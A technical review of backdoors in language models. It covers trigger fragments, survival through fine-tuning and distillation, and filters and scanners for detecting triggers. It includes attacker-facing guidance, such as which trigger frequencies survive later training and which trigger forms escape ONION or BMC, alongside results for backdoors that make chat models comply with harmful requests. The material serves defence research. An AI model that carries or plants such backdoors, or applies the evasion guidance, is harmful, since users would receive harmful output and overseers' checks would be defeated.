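In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) report that "alternative trigger words" also activated backdoors that made Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. The alternatives in their results are all fragments of the original triggers, such as "BadMag", "Magic" and "gic" for "BadMagic".

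| Inserted text | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic | 70% | 50% |
| BadMagi | 40% | 42% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| Bad | 34% | 26% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |

Each rate comes from only 50 requests, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and small differences between fragments mean little. But the drop from 50% to 6% in Qwen is far too large to be chance, and it contradicts Li and colleagues' conclusion that the effect hardly depends on the trigger's exact form.

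The comparison has no unrelated word as a control. Llama-2 complied with 32% of requests containing just "gic", which might mean that the backdoor responds to a tiny fragment or that fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals in general. Qwen complied with only 6% of requests containing "gic", which limits how much a general weakening can explain in that model. Qwen's rates of 38% for "BadMag" and 26% for "Bad" are therefore better evidence of partial activation than the higher rates in Llama-2.

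Removing one letter from a trigger can change how the tokeniser divides it, so a fragment that looks close to the original may give the model quite different tokens. This may be why "BadMagi" did worse than the shorter "BadMag" in Llama-2, though with samples of 50 the difference could also be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also conclude that the trigger's position in the prompt has little effect. Most of their results support this, but in Llama-2 the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 66% of requests at the start of the prompt and 18% at the end. Raghuram and colleagues found that position had large effects. A model trained with "tell me seriously" at the end of reviews responded to the phrase 99.23% of the time there, but only 35.20% of the time at random positions. When the phrase had always followed the tenth word in training, the model responded at least 83% of the time wherever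 they put it. They suggest that a phrase in the middle of a text breaks up the sentence around it. Training on such text may help the model recognise the phrase elsewhere.

### When a trigger is an exact string

The formal rule for a backdoor treats the trigger as an exact string, which the input either contains or doesn't. The experiments call for a broader definition. Let the trigger region be the set of inputs x for which

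P-backdoored(payload | x) − P-clean(payload | x) ≥ τ,

where τ is a cut-off that the tester chooses. The trigger is an exact string if every input in this set contains it, and otherwise it is one member of a larger region.

Whether a variant falls inside the region can depend on the cut-off τ. For the cinema sentence, the region at τ = 0.5 includes the versions ending in "with my friends" and "last weekend" but not the one ending in "at a nearby cinema", which reached 33.82 points. At τ = 0.3, it includes all three. For the model trained only on "James Bond", with the 20% error rate as a baseline, the phrase stays inside the region at τ = 0.5 when one word is added in the middle (54 points) but not when two are added (30 points). These rates are averages over many test inputs, so individual inputs may fall on either side of the cut-off.

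A trigger can also tolerate one kind of change but not another. Gaperon's trigger tolerates most changes in word order but not shuffled tokens. Yang and colleagues' three-word trigger works in any order and within almost any sentence, but only if all three words are present. Testing for omissions therefore reveals little about substitutions. Likewise, Souly and colleagues' near-trigger tests might miss a backdoor that responds to half of its trigger.

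The range of inputs that activate a backdoor depends heavily on which inputs the training data rules out as triggers. Near misses with correct labels made Yang and colleagues' backdoor much more precise, while ordinary clean examples didn't stop parts of the cinema sentence from working as triggers. But precision doesn't always require near misses. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions and on harmful questions with and without the trigger. They describe no near misses in this data, yet near-trigger accuracy remained high. An unusual trigger may be easier to distinguish from similar phrases than a chatty sentence about the cinema, although the two tests also differ in what they change.

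Varied poisoned examples make a backdoor activate on a wider range of inputs. If the trigger words appear in many positions, or several similar triggers share one payload, the model has to learn what the examples have in common, so the backdoor also activates on inputs that were never in the training data.

In edited models, the region instead arises because each token's share of the edit depends on how far its key overlaps with the trigger's. There is therefore no sharp boundary between a match and a mismatch, and a substitute word can get most of the push towards the payload even if its meaning is not close to the trigger's. Model editing has no direct counterpart to near-miss examples. To exclude a particular near miss, the edit would also have to protect that phrase's key, which is harder the more that key resembles the trigger's.

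## Triggers through later fine-tuning and distillation

Before a backdoored model reaches users, its new owner often fine-tunes it for a particular task or distills it into a smaller model. Either step can weaken the backdoor, even if the owner doesn't know it exists. A rare trigger tends to help the backdoor survive fine-tuning but makes it less likely to pass to the smaller model.

### Why fine-tuning changes an absent word less

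A language model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. If a token never appears in the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning will probably change its row very little. But all tokens share the model's other weights, so a trigger's absence from the data only partly protects the backdoor from being changed.

A single feed-forward layer shows what the protection depends on. The layer returns Wk for a token with key vector k. Let g be the gradient of the training error with respect to that output, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. One training step on this token changes W by −ηgkᵀ, so the output for the trigger's key k∗ changes by

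−ηg(kᵀk∗).

The trigger's output therefore changes more when its key overlaps with the keys in the new data. In the earlier two-dimensional example of weight edits, the ordinary key was (8, 0.5). Its overlap kᵀk∗ is 80.5 with the common trigger (10, 1) and 9.5 with the rare trigger (1, 3), so the same training step moves the common trigger's output about eight times as far. This is only a rough guide, because real training changes every layer, including those that produce the keys.

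The direction of the correction g also matters. The corrections from sentences containing a word add up if the word helps to predict the right answer, but much of their effect cancels out if they point in different directions.

### Embedding similarity and forgetting in BERT

In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tested how forgetting depends on a trigger's similarity to the fine-tuning data. They planted backdoors in BERT so that each trigger produced a fixed internal output, then fine-tuned the model to classify film reviews, toxic posts or spam. The payload was whichever label the new classifier gave to that fixed output.

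One study sorted possible triggers into four levels by their distance from the fine-tuning data. Level 1 tokens appeared in that data. Level 2 tokens did not, but had embeddings close to those of Level 1 tokens, and Levels 3 and 4 were each one step further away. With six random tokens per level, Level 1 had by far the lowest average activation rate, under 20% on the spam data. The average rose with distance, and activation rates within a level became more alike.

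This fits the overlap account, but Level 1 tokens may have been weaker triggers from the start. Many of them probably also occurred in the clean text that Zhang and colleagues used while planting the backdoor, and training on that text would have competed with the backdoor. There is no activation rate from before fine-tuning to check this against, because the classifier did not exist yet.

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, found a less consistent pattern with a similar backdoor in BERT. After fine-tuning on 8,000 Amazon reviews, they measured the average number of copies of the trigger needed to change a review's label. A lower number means a stronger trigger. The table shows some of the words from two of their experiments.

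| Trigger | Occurrences in fine-tuning data | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| the | 40,124 | 1.72 |
| that | 8,055 | 4.29 |
| useful | 128 | 3.46 |
| can | 2,435 | 2.13 |
| great | 2,886 | 8.40 |
| bad | 931 | 14.8 |
| disappointed | 492 | 2.58 |

"The" survived better than "useful", although it was over 300 times as frequent. Shen, Ji and colleagues conclude that a word's frequency may not matter, but its relevance to the new task does. This agrees with the role of g in the formula. "The" appears in both praise and complaints, while "bad" appears mostly in complaints, so fine-tuning consistently pushes the model to treat "bad" differently. Frequency may still matter for words the task depends on, since "great" needed more copies than the less frequent "love" and "best", and "bad" needed more than "waste" and "disappointed".

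The result for "the" is weaker evidence of survival than the figure of 1.72 copies suggests, because those copies were added to reviews that already contained the word about five times each (40,124 / 8,000). Shen, Ji and colleagues had planted this backdoor with several copies of the trigger in each poisoned text, and they found that the model gave the payload only when the word occurred often enough. The number of repetitions had apparently become part of the trigger. In a separate test, triggers planted with one copy per text needed 1.23 copies on average after fine-tuning, and those planted with nine needed 10.09.

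They also compared nine long words, which BERT's tokeniser split into one to nine tokens. Calculated from their published values, the correlation between the number of tokens and the number of copies needed is −0.05 on Amazon reviews and −0.02 on tweets, so there is no trend with length. However, they tested only one word of each length and no phrases. Each trigger also had a different target output, and another of their experiments found that the target affected strength more than the trigger's embedding did. The different targets could hide a modest effect of length, and they make the comparisons of word frequency less certain.

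The amount of new data had a clearer effect. Most triggers began to weaken when the fine-tuning set reached 128,000 reviews, and at 512,000 the backdoor no longer worked. Training on the same small set for up to 25 passes weakened most triggers at first, but the effect then levelled off.

Using a rare trigger does even less to help a backdoor survive fine-tuning in some newer models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested simple triggers, which usually consist of a rare token. After fine-tuning on clean film reviews, their persistence fell to 0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and below 5% in LLaMA3.2-1B. The backdoor also applied to film reviews, so the clean examples may have corrected how the model handled the whole sentence, even though they never contained the trigger.

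### Why rare triggers seldom reach a student

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. In text distillation, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the student trains on the answers. In logit distillation, the student also learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token.

If the trigger never occurs in the prompts, a precise backdoor never activates in the teacher, and the student has no payload to copy. A common trigger word can affect the student even when it only partly activates the backdoor. Suppose the word raises the teacher's probability of starting in French from almost zero to 2%. If the teacher always writes its most probable word, its text stays in English, so only a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities is exposed to the 2% each time the word occurs.

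*Pay Attention to the Triggers* first tested six older backdoors that made Llama 2 models comply with harmful requests. The trigger tokens occurred in about 1% of the instructions in Alpaca, the dataset used for logit distillation. The student models' activation rates were between 0.7% and 5.7%, at most three percentage points above their false activation rates. With 300 test prompts, a gap that small is hard to distinguish from chance.

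Five of the six teachers were weak tests because their activation rates were only 10% to 37%. The sixth was a more convincing test because its activation rate was 93.3% and its student's was only 2.0%.

The study then used triggers made of several words that were each common in the distillation prompts but rarely appeared together. Each word alone could still make the teacher slightly more likely to produce the payload. The table shows the results when the payload was a switch to French, with a Llama-3.1-8B teacher, a Llama-3.2-3B student and trigger words chosen from Alpaca.

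| Model | Activation rate | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 92.1% | 4.4% |
| Student, general instructions (Alpaca) | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Student, coding instructions | 50.2% | 1.9% |
| Student, user conversations | 13.4% | 3.5% |
| Student, maths problems | 10.6% | 0.2% |

Students of a clean teacher answered in French 0.0% of the time, so the false activation rates in the table are all leakage. Changing only the student's learning rate moved the activation rate on Alpaca between 28.1% and 76.9%, so a trigger has no single transfer rate.

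Distillation can turn a precise backdoor in the teacher into a general loss of refusals in the student, because some students learn the payload with little or no dependence on the trigger. A Mistral student trained by a Llama 2 teacher with a compliance backdoor complied with 20.7% of harmful requests with the trigger and 21.1% without it. A Qwen2.5 student had an activation rate of 63.3%, but its false activation rate was 45.3%, compared with 4.3% for its teacher.

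### How word frequency affects transfer

To study frequency more directly, *Pay Attention to the Triggers* ranked possible trigger words in six ways:

- the most frequent words in the distillation data
- words frequent in the data but uncommon in general English
- words as frequent as those but ordinary in English
- frequent words that never all appeared in the same example
- less frequent words
- words absent from the data

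The chosen words each appeared between zero and about 7,000 times in Alpaca. The study reports a positive correlation between frequency and transfer, clearest for the French payload, but shows the values only in charts and gives no coefficient. No ranking worked best on every dataset.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the trigger fixed but removed every Alpaca example that contained any of its words, then gradually put those examples back. Transfer increased as the examples returned, and most of the increase came from examples with only one of the words. This is better evidence than the correlation because the trigger didn't change. But the dataset also grew, which may account for part of the increase.

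*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models, with a fixed refusal as the payload. Of the four triggers tested, which included a rare word and two numbers, the one made of frequent words transferred best. The table gives that trigger's activation rates after distillation on Dolly, a collection of general instructions. The teachers' rates were 99% and 100%.

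| Student | Text distillation | Logit distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The unmodified students refused at most 1.5% of the same prompts, so text distillation passed on almost none of the backdoor. Frequent words helped the backdoor transfer only when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities. Even then, frequency was not the only factor, since in both model families the smaller student learned much less of the backdoor from the same teacher.

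### A rare trigger in the distillation prompts

A rare string can reach a student model if someone puts it into the distillation prompts. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) added "tq" to 150 of 3,000 prompts, again with a fixed refusal as the payload. They also tested the models with six other two-letter strings to see whether the models had learned "tq" specifically.

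| Model and trigger position | With "tq" | With another string | With nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama teacher, end of prompt | 100.0% | 70.6% | 0.1% |
| Llama student, end of prompt | 96.9% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen teacher, end of prompt | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen student, end of prompt | 95.0% | 43.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemma teacher, random position | 99.9% | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemma student, random position | 79.2% | 25.5% | 5.8% |

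The Qwen teacher responded to almost any odd ending, which a test without added strings would have missed. The Llama student was far more precise than its teacher, while the Gemma student was less precise. Distillation can therefore change which inputs activate the backdoor even when the activation rate stays high.

The high rates for triggers at the end of the prompt do not prove that the students inherited the backdoor from their teachers. Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher, using the same prompts with human-written answers and the payload after each triggered prompt. In Llama, the gap between "tq" and the other strings was 88.6 points without a teacher and 91.0 with one. In Gemma, it was 77.1 and 80.5. Both students had learned most of the backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples. The Qwen student did need its teacher, as its gap was 1.3 points without one and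 51.3 with one.

In this experiment "tq" was rare in ordinary language but appeared in 5% of the prompts, about as often as "explain" in the chat collections discussed earlier. A word as rare as "petrichor" was in UltraChat would occur only 0.24 times, on average, in 3,000 prompts. The result is therefore consistent with the finding that rare triggers seldom transfer, and it applies mainly when an attacker can influence the prompts as well as the teacher.

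Text distillation can pass on a backdoor when the teacher's text contains the payload. Qwen students trained only on their teachers' text refused on 62% of the prompts ending in "tq".

### Removing one backdoor can remove others

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the new training data contains the trigger of a different backdoor. It studied six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. The payloads were French, German, positive sentiment, negative sentiment, capital letters, lower-case letters, and two fixed sentences. Every trigger consisted of three unusual words.

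To remove one backdoor, they trained the model on web text that sometimes contained that backdoor's trigger, followed by an ordinary continuation. They then measured the activation rates of all the backdoors. As a control, they trained the model on up to about 84 million tokens of similar text without any triggers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the control training left the backdoors intact. This fits the idea that rare triggers survive when the new data lacks them. It contrasts with the near-total forgetting in the 2025 film-review experiments. The two studies differ in model size, task and training, so the cause of the contrast is unclear.

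Removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, while removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors barely affected it. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the others. In Gaperon-8B, which had acquired its French and German backdoors during pre-training, removing either one also removed the other. Scores on general tests stayed within about a point of the control model's.

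One explanation is that the models learned to ignore any group of three odd words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out with the triggers they used. But the payload must also matter, because triggers of the same form usually kept working when the payload was a fixed sentence.

The researchers also tried a different form of trigger, replacing the words for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji backdoor. This suggests that transfer doesn't require triggers of the same form, though the evidence comes from a single pair of backdoors.

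The researchers explain the pattern by comparing how each removal changed the model's internal activations. For each attention head and feed-forward part, they measured the size of the change on text ending with a trigger, such as the French one. Other removals suppressed the French backdoor more often when their changes were closer to those from removing the French backdoor itself. The rank correlation between the distance separating the two sets of changes and the remaining activation rate was about 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.72 in Gaperon-8B.

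Some of this correlation follows from the method. Once a model stops switching to French after the trigger, its activations at that point will probably look more like those of a model whose French backdoor was deliberately removed. The measure also compares only the sizes of changes, so two changes in different directions can look alike. The correlation is therefore more useful as evidence that the removals had similar effects than as an explanation of why they did.

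### The best frequency depends on the next training step

An attacker who expects ordinary fine-tuning is safer with a rare trigger unrelated to the new task, though the film-review results show that such a trigger may still fail. Frequent words work better as triggers if the model will be distilled through its logits on clean prompts. They barely help in text distillation, where the trigger has to appear in the prompts often enough for the teacher to write the payload.

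A combination of common words is meant to have both advantages, because the words are common individually but rarely appear together. The overlap formula suggests that ordinary fine-tuning would weaken such a trigger faster than a rare string, especially if the words mattered for the new task. The distillation experiments don't test this prediction, because they measure transfer to a student model.

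These findings have uneven support from recent models. The tests of embedding similarity and trigger length date from 2021 and used BERT, and none of the later studies described here repeats them on a chat model. The advantage of frequent words in logit distillation is better supported, with results on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 in 2025 and on Qwen3 and Gemma in 2026. The finding that removing one backdoor can suppress others covers six fairly recent models but comes from a single study.

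## Finding triggers in prompts and training data

Someone who doesn't know a model's trigger can still search for it in users' prompts and, if the backdoor came from data poisoning, in the training data. How well either search works depends heavily on how much the trigger differs from ordinary language.

### Deleting words that don't fit

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed a filter that deletes words which make a text harder to predict. A small language model, GPT-2, calculates the perplexity of the whole text, then recalculates it with one word left out at a time. The suspicion score of word i is

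fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ,

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full text and pᵢ its perplexity without that word. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the model.

One of their examples is "I really love cf this 3D movie". Suppose GPT-2 gives each of the six real words a probability of 1/20 and "cf" a probability of one in a million. Without "cf", the perplexity is 20. With it, the perplexity is

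(20⁶ × 1,000,000)^(1/7) ≈ 94,

so "cf" scores about 74. An extra word that fits the sentence, with a probability of 1/20 like the others, leaves the perplexity at 20 and scores 0. The same common word in a place where it makes no sense might have a probability of 1/10,000, which gives a score of 29. ONION therefore measures how badly a word fits its context. A meaningless string fits badly everywhere, whereas "here" fits well in many sentences.

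The score also shrinks as the text gets longer. In a text of 60 real words, the same "cf" would score only about 4.

Qi and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger in BERT, using short film reviews and random insertion.

| Trigger | Activation rate | With ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 40.3% |
| Moderately common word | 99.96% | 32.9% |
| Very common word | 93.3% | 38.6% |
| Whole sentence | 100% | 75.6% |

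ONION worked about as well on common words as on rare ones, probably because a common word inserted at a random position also reads badly. This result is weak evidence about how ONION would handle a common word that a user types where it belongs. The sentence trigger was much harder to remove. *RAP* (2021), a study of a competing filter, explains that a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity, so ONION finds no outlier to delete.

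Ordinary words can look as suspicious as triggers. ONION gave the trigger "mb" a suspicion score of 86.88 in one poisoned review and gave "soccer" 86.90 in a clean one, so no threshold could have removed "mb" and kept "soccer". It deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean review, mostly rare ones. BERT's accuracy on clean reviews fell by only about one to two points, but a chat model can't answer a question about what "petrichor" means if the filter has deleted that word.

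### Triggers that a surprise filter misses

In *Probe before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) flagged a prompt if its highest ONION score passed a threshold, without deleting anything. They set the threshold so that 5% of untriggered prompts were flagged. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that ONION flagged in two sets of harmful requests.

| Trigger | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
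|---|---|---|
| 23—/**9821;— | 100% | 96% |
| SpyL4bb | 97% | 91% |
| CalatheaOrnata | 70% | 31% |
| Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra | 62% | 87% |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 36% | 15% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 9% | 5% |
| SUDO | 4% | 0% |

ONION easily caught strings with digits and symbols but struggled with ordinary words run together. It almost never caught "SUDO", although that string is short and looks odd to a human reader. On MaliciousInstruct, ONION gave a prompt with "SUDO" a higher score than an untriggered prompt in only 43.1% of pairs, worse than guessing. Many untriggered prompts presumably contained words to which GPT-2 assigned a lower probability. The result for "CalatheaOrnata" varied by 39 points between the two sets, so detection depends on the surrounding prompt as well as the trigger.

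Yi and colleagues' own method, BEAT, detects a trigger by its effect on the model, regardless of its appearance. BEAT adds the user's prompt to a probe, which is a fixed harmful request that the model reliably refuses. It then samples ten short replies and measures how far they differ in meaning from the model's replies to the probe alone. If the prompt contains the trigger, the model tends to stop refusing the probe, and the replies change sharply. At the same false alarm rate, BEAT caught 100% of the prompts containing each trigger in the table.

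To use BEAT, a tester doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like but must know what kind of payload to expect. A probe built around refusals would not reveal a backdoor that makes the model switch to French. BEAT also did somewhat worse when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of fixed words, ranking triggered above untriggered prompts in 93.7% of pairs, compared with at least 98.4% for the fixed triggers. Yi and colleagues had expected some loss, since joining two texts can disturb the structure that serves as the trigger.

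### Both filters on edited chat models

Yin and colleagues tested ONION and BEAT on three edited versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all with the trigger "cf". One of the backdoors came from JailbreakEdit, an earlier editing method. The backdoors were again designed to make the model comply with harmful requests. To measure the filters' side effects, they counted refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

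| Backdoor | Activation: no filter | ONION | BEAT | Harmless prompts refused: no filter | ONION | BEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerEdit | 53.5% | 14.5% | 10.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| DualEdit | 37.2% | 11.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| JailbreakEdit | 26.7% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 22.8% | 24.4% | 25.6% |

The clean model complied with 1.0% of the triggered requests and refused 4.0% of the harmless prompts. ONION and BEAT therefore removed most of the activation, but none of the backdoored models returned to the clean model's compliance rate. ONION raised refusals of harmless prompts by only 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points, and BEAT by 0.4 to 2.8. The JailbreakEdit model already refused many harmless prompts before filtering, so the edit caused its high refusal rate. Self-Reminder, a defence that adds a safety reminder to the prompt, reduced activation by a similar amount but raised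 the JailbreakEdit model's refusals of harmless prompts to 40.0%.

The figures allow an estimate of how often ONION missed "cf". If m is the share of prompts in which the trigger survived, and deleting it returned the model to its untriggered rate (2.3% for SteerEdit), then

53.5m + 2.3(1 − m) = 14.5,

which gives m ≈ 0.24. The same calculation gives 0.27 for DualEdit and 0.15 for JailbreakEdit. Qi and colleagues' BERT experiment had a similar miss rate, with the trigger surviving in 222 of 912 reviews, or 24%. The estimate is rough, because ONION can also delete a word that the harmful request needs, which would lower compliance even where "cf" survived.

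BEAT failed to stop about a fifth of the activations, although it had caught every triggered prompt in Yi and colleagues' tests. This may be because these edited backdoors are weaker. If a trigger works on only half of harmful requests, the model will often refuse BEAT's probe even when the trigger is present.

Yin and colleagues did not run the filters on their other triggers. For the model whose trigger was "here", adding the word raised compliance by less than five points, so even a filter that always deleted the added word could lower compliance by no more than that. They warn against relying on a list of known trigger strings, because "ek" worked as well as "cf".

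### Did the trigger reach the model?

ONION tries to delete the trigger from the input but leaves the backdoor in the model. In the BERT experiment, the backdoor activated on 100% of inputs where the trigger survived and 18% of those where ONION deleted it. The overall activation rate of 38% is an average across these two very different groups.

The same mixture can arise in a test with no filter. The software around a chat model often rewrites a conversation before the model receives it, for example by dropping the oldest messages, cutting a long document to fit a length limit, or replacing earlier turns with a summary. If one of these steps removes the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes the test, whether or not it has a backdoor.

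Let d be the share of test runs in which the trigger arrives, A the activation rate when it does, and F the false activation rate. The tester will measure

dA + (1 − d)F.

If a backdoor is triggered by a switch to French, activates 90% of the time when the switch occurs and never activates otherwise, then testing it on runs where only 20% contain the switch gives a measured activation rate of 18%. A tester who had just fine-tuned the model on clean text might wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning had removed most of the backdoor.

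The form of the trigger affects d. A long phrase is more likely than a single token to be split when the software cuts the text, and half a phrase may still activate the backdoor. A summary will probably omit a meaningless trigger such as "cf", but it may paraphrase a natural sentence. Whether the paraphrase activates the backdoor depends on how closely the text must match the original trigger.

Software may cut or summarise a prompt before it reaches the model, so a tester should save the final token sequence the model received and look for the trigger there, not in the original text. The tester should calculate the activation rate separately for runs in which the trigger reached the model. A matching run without the trigger helps check whether the software inserts the same words itself. Moving the trigger to different positions shows whether a low rate comes from the model or from where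 the software cuts the text. If the software summarises the prompt, an exact search isn't enough, because it would count a reworded trigger as missing.

Users are protected in a setting where the trigger rarely reaches the model. But that protection comes from the software, so a shorter conversation or a higher length limit could remove it.

### Searching training data for repetition

A poisoned dataset has to repeat its trigger, because the model learns the backdoor from what the poisoned examples have in common. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a filter on this idea in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*. They treat a backdoor as the memorisation of one element of a sentence, which can be a word, a phrase, a grammatical structure or a style. They say a model has memorised an element with strength β if, for any input that lacks the element and does not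 already get the payload label, adding the element produces that label with probability at least β.

Their theoretical argument connects memorisation to repetition. Let N be the number of training examples that contain the trigger and m the number of different models that training could produce. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R < R̂ + √[(ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)],

where R is the error rate on new triggered inputs, meaning how often the payload fails to appear, and R̂ is the same rate on the training examples. Four times as many repetitions halve the square-root term. However, this is only an upper limit on the error. It doesn't prove that a few repetitions can't be enough, and for a real network m is so large that the limit may say very little.

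In BERT trained on 6,920 film-review sentences, the backdoor's activation rate stayed below 50% when 25 or fewer sentences were poisoned, and rose as more were poisoned.

The filter, called BMC (Bad Memorization Cleanser), first trains a model on all the data. It then lists every element that occurs in more than 0.5% of the examples. In the film reviews, this reduced 15,104 different words to 368 candidates. BMC adds each candidate to training examples that lack it. If the model then gives a single label to at least 85% of those examples, BMC treats the candidate as a trigger and deletes every example that contains it. It then trains a new model on the remaining examples.

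Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger (a word, a sentence, a grammatical structure and a biblical style), BMC lowered BERT's average activation rate from 93.41% to 11.20%. Accuracy on clean text fell from 92.74% to 91.89%. Models trained without the poisoned examples still gave the payload label to about 10% of triggered inputs on average, so BMC removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. In the same comparison, a one-word trigger in news articles still activated the backdoor 97.26% of the time after ONION was applied. The articles are longer than the film reviews, so this result is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which the score shrinks as the text gets longer.

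BMC's clearest mistakes involved words that legitimately predict a label. In a hate-speech dataset, it found the trigger "tq" but also removed every example containing any of three common insults. Accuracy on clean text fell by about five points.

Wang and colleagues also tested one generative model, Alpaca 7B, with the name "Joe Biden" as the trigger and a negative tone as the payload. BMC lowered the activation rate from 44.5% to 0.0%. Using an ordinary name did not protect the backdoor here, because the search depends on a word's repetition and effect, not on how unusual it is. But BMC deletes every example that contains the trigger, so it removes more data when the word is common, and a trigger such as "the" would require deleting most English text.

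Several forms of trigger should escape the search:

- **Triggers below the frequency cut-off.** In a dataset of 6,920 examples, 0.5% is about 35 examples, but in a million it is 5,000. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share, so a cut-off based on share becomes less safe as the dataset grows.
- **Sets of separate words.** BMC tests single words and continuous phrases. A backdoor that needs "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" together, in any order, might not respond to any element on the list.
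- **Triggers tied to a position.** BMC inserts candidates at random positions. Wang and colleagues doubt that poisoning can tie a trigger to one position, but Raghuram and colleagues' phrase, planted at the end of reviews, fell far short of BMC's 85% requirement at random positions.
- **Triggers that change with each input.** These have no repeated element to count. Wang and colleagues argue that such backdoors work well only if the attacker also controls the training process.

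### Looking odd or firing by accident

The properties that keep a trigger from firing by accident also tend to make it easier to filter out. In Yin and colleagues' edited models, "cf" hardly leaked but was easy to filter out, while "here" would often pass as normal English but leaked heavily. Defenders therefore benefit from using both a surprise filter and tests on ordinary prompts, because each is more likely to catch triggers that the other misses.

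This rule is much weaker for phrases made of ordinary words. Each word looks normal, yet Zhang and Pei's sets of two or more keywords rarely activated the backdoor by accident, and ONION mostly failed to detect the phrase "GlobalWarmingIsReal!"

Parts of such a phrase may also work as triggers, as with the cinema sentence, unless the training data includes near misses. A fixed sentence is also still easy to find in poisoned training data, where BMC cut one sentence trigger's activation rate from 100% to 12.88%. Sets of scattered keywords may avoid both problems, but neither Zhang and Pei nor Wang and colleagues tested them against a search for repeated elements. If a backdoor was planted by model editing, there is no poisoned dataset to search, so defenders can examine only the prompts and the model itself.

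## Recovering a trigger from the model itself

People who download a finished model seldom have its training data, so they usually can't search that data for repeated phrases. Prompt filters help only once somebody has typed the trigger. Several methods instead try to recover the trigger from the model's replies or weights.

### Triggers that turn up in replies

The easiest way to recover a trigger is to wait for the model to write it in a reply, which is called trigger disclosure. Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025) measured disclosure in *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* for JailbreakEdit, the editing method whose backdoors Yin and colleagues later ran through prompt filters. They planted six triggers in chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and counted the replies that contained the trigger.

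| Trigger | 13B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| cf | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Veracity | 2.31% | 0.00% |
| Embourgeoisement | 6.15% | 0.00% |
| Love | 8.97% | 3.85% |
| Ineffable Intrinsic Epiphany | 13.33% | 1.03% |
| Descartes | 21.54% | 2.56% |

Every percentage matches a whole number of replies out of 390, the size of the paper's DAN prompt set. If the percentages were calculated from 390 replies, 21.54% is 84 replies, and the zero for "cf" is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%.

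Chen and colleagues attribute the higher rates for meaningful words partly to their frequency in training data. The table fits this explanation poorly. "Embourgeoisement" is surely rarer than "veracity", yet the 13B model produced it in 24 replies, compared with 9 for "veracity". "Love" is by far the most common of the meaningful words, but "Descartes" appeared more than twice as often in the replies. The three-word phrase rarely occurs as a whole, yet it came second. Whether a trigger has meaning fits the results better than its frequency does, at least for the 13B model, which produced all five meaningful triggers and never "cf".

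Their account doesn't make clear whether the prompts already contained the trigger. If they did, the model may simply have repeated a word from the prompt. A request that ends in "Descartes" seems to be about the philosopher or addressed to him, so a reply might well mention him. Such repetition would explain why meaningful words do worse, but it wouldn't help a tester who doesn't know the trigger and so can't put it in the prompt. Their account also gives no figure for the unedited models, which probably write "love" now and then.

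Chen and colleagues call their result "trigger leakage", but Jiang and colleagues use that phrase for false activation, which is a different result. The two findings about "love" therefore don't confirm each other.

### Microsoft's scanner

Researchers can recover much more from a poisoned model, because it was trained on the trigger many times. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft relies on this repetition. It needs only the model's files and works in four steps.

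1. It draws out training text. A chat model's input normally has a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's words. The scanner supplies the marker and stops, so the model writes a user message of its own, often one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different ways of sampling the output.
2. It looks for recurring fragments. It groups outputs that share short strings of characters, keeps the strings found in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. Only the largest group goes forward.
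3. It cuts the fragments into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few neutral prompts, and gives it a score. The ten pieces with the lowest scores become the candidates.
4. It lets the model answer prompts with and without each candidate, and reports a backdoor if any candidate changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step is an average over the neutral prompts p of

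γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p),

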